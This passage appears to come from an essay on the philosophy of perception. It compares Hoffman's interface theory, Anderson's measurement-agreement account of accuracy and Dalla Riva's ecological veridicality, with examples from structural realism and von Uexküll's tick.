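Instruments can also recover distinctions that the senses merge. A spectrometer displays different numbers for two lights that look identical to a human eye. The person reading it only has to tell ten digits apart, which is enough to record a measurement to any precision, and the digits don't have to resemble light. So an encoding that evolved for finding food and avoiding predators doesn't limit what the people who have it can discover. Selection did not tune the spectrometer's response to human payoffs, though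 human concepts may still mislead people when they decide which instruments to build and how to describe the results.

Hoffman and colleagues agree that science can continue. A scientist can propose a structure for the world and a rule connecting it to perception, work out what people should observe, and check whether they do. If this method works, it can also test theories in which the world has space and time, and successful predictions would support those theories. Some physicists expect a future theory to replace space-time with something more basic, but the evidence for that would come from physics, not from payoffs. Such a theory need not make space unreal, just as explaining a gas's temperature by the motion of its molecules does not make the temperature unreal.

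### Accuracy as agreement between measurements

Barton Anderson, the vision scientist who made the argument about salt levels, proposes a different account of accuracy, in which perception is accurate to the extent that it sorts things into the same groups as another measuring procedure. People can inspect the world only by observing it in some way, so they can't compare a percept with the world as it is in itself. They can compare only *observables*, the results of different ways of observing or measuring.

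A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same cool room. A thermometer gives the same reading for both, so by that standard touch is wrong. But metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood, so touch agrees with a measurement of heat flow. Anderson argues that researchers who pick a physical property and count every departure from it as an error assume they know what the sense evolved to track. To show that a perception is inaccurate, they would have to show that no measurable property matches its groupings, which is very hard.

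Hoffman and colleagues instead define an illusion as a perception that fails to guide adaptive behaviour. They give the example of miraculin, a protein in certain red berries that makes sour food taste sweet for more than an hour. It is odd to ask what a molecule's true taste is, but the sweetness counts as an illusion because an animal that urgently needed sugar would eat the wrong food. This definition works less well when some errors do more harm than others. A person who sees a hosepipe as a snake and jumps away may be following the best possible policy, so the perception would not count as an illusion. On Anderson's account it is a mistake, because a closer look gives a different result.

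His standard can be too easy to meet, because a researcher who searches long enough will find a measurable property that fits almost any grouping. For example, "brown, glossy and dimpled" fits the beetle's grouping. The test is useful only if the researcher has an independent reason for choosing the property. Two procedures may also agree because they share a fault, though this is less likely when they work in different ways.

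Anderson accepts that science would continue unchanged if interface theory were true, but adds that the same would be true if everything were an illusion. If so, no experiment could distinguish a world of real objects from a perfectly lawful interface. In a passage that Dalla Riva quotes, Anderson concludes that one can accept the importance of fitness without accepting Hoffman's conclusions about knowledge and reality.

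### Real differences of unknown nature

Ecological veridicality supports a modest form of realism. Suppose a frog's eggs do better in one pool than in another, even though the frog, its condition and its behaviour are the same in both. The difference in payoff must then come from the pools. A frog that tells them apart is responding to a difference that exists whether or not any frog notices it. Hoffman can hardly object, since he also treats payoff as depending on the state of the world.

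We cannot tell from the frog's success how the pools differ. Its percepts would be just as useful if the pools differed in some property unknown to science, as long as the effects on the eggs were the same. Dalla Riva therefore claims only accuracy relative to an animal's tasks, not absolute truth.

This resembles *structural realism*, the view that science can discover how things are related without discovering what they are in themselves. The philosopher John Worrall's standard example is the physicist Augustin Fresnel, who in the 1820s worked out how much light glass reflects and how much it lets through. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, a substance that does not exist, but his equations survive in modern physics. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, argues similarly that perception can be truthful about relations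 even if it is not truthful about objects, and that selection should favour this.

Ecological veridicality guarantees less than structural realism requires, because it does not constrain the relations among percepts. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a similar problem for Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. Any collection with enough members can be arranged in any pattern, so someone who knows only that some pattern exists knows little more than how many things there are.

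Knowledge of an action's consequences is less arbitrary. Richens and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that an agent that is good at many multi-step goals must have information about which states its actions lead to. Such agents therefore support structural realism better than the payoff models do, although the theorem does not show what the states are made of.

Both sides of the debate also claim the biologist Jakob von Uexküll as a forerunner. He held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, made up of the few things it can detect and act on. His best-known example is the tick. It waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off through their skin, and then drops. If it lands on something warm, it finds a hairless spot and bites. It does not distinguish a deer from a dog, and von Uexküll reported that it will drink any liquid at the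 right temperature.

Hoffman and colleagues cite the *Umwelt* as related to their own idea, and Dalla Riva says his theory partly formalises it. The tick fits either description. It perceives almost nothing of the deer, but smell and warmth usually distinguish a meal from a leaf. The example gives less support to the claim that reality contains no objects. Von Uexküll could explain the tick's world only because he also knew about deer, dogs and the chemistry of skin, most of which a tick cannot detect.
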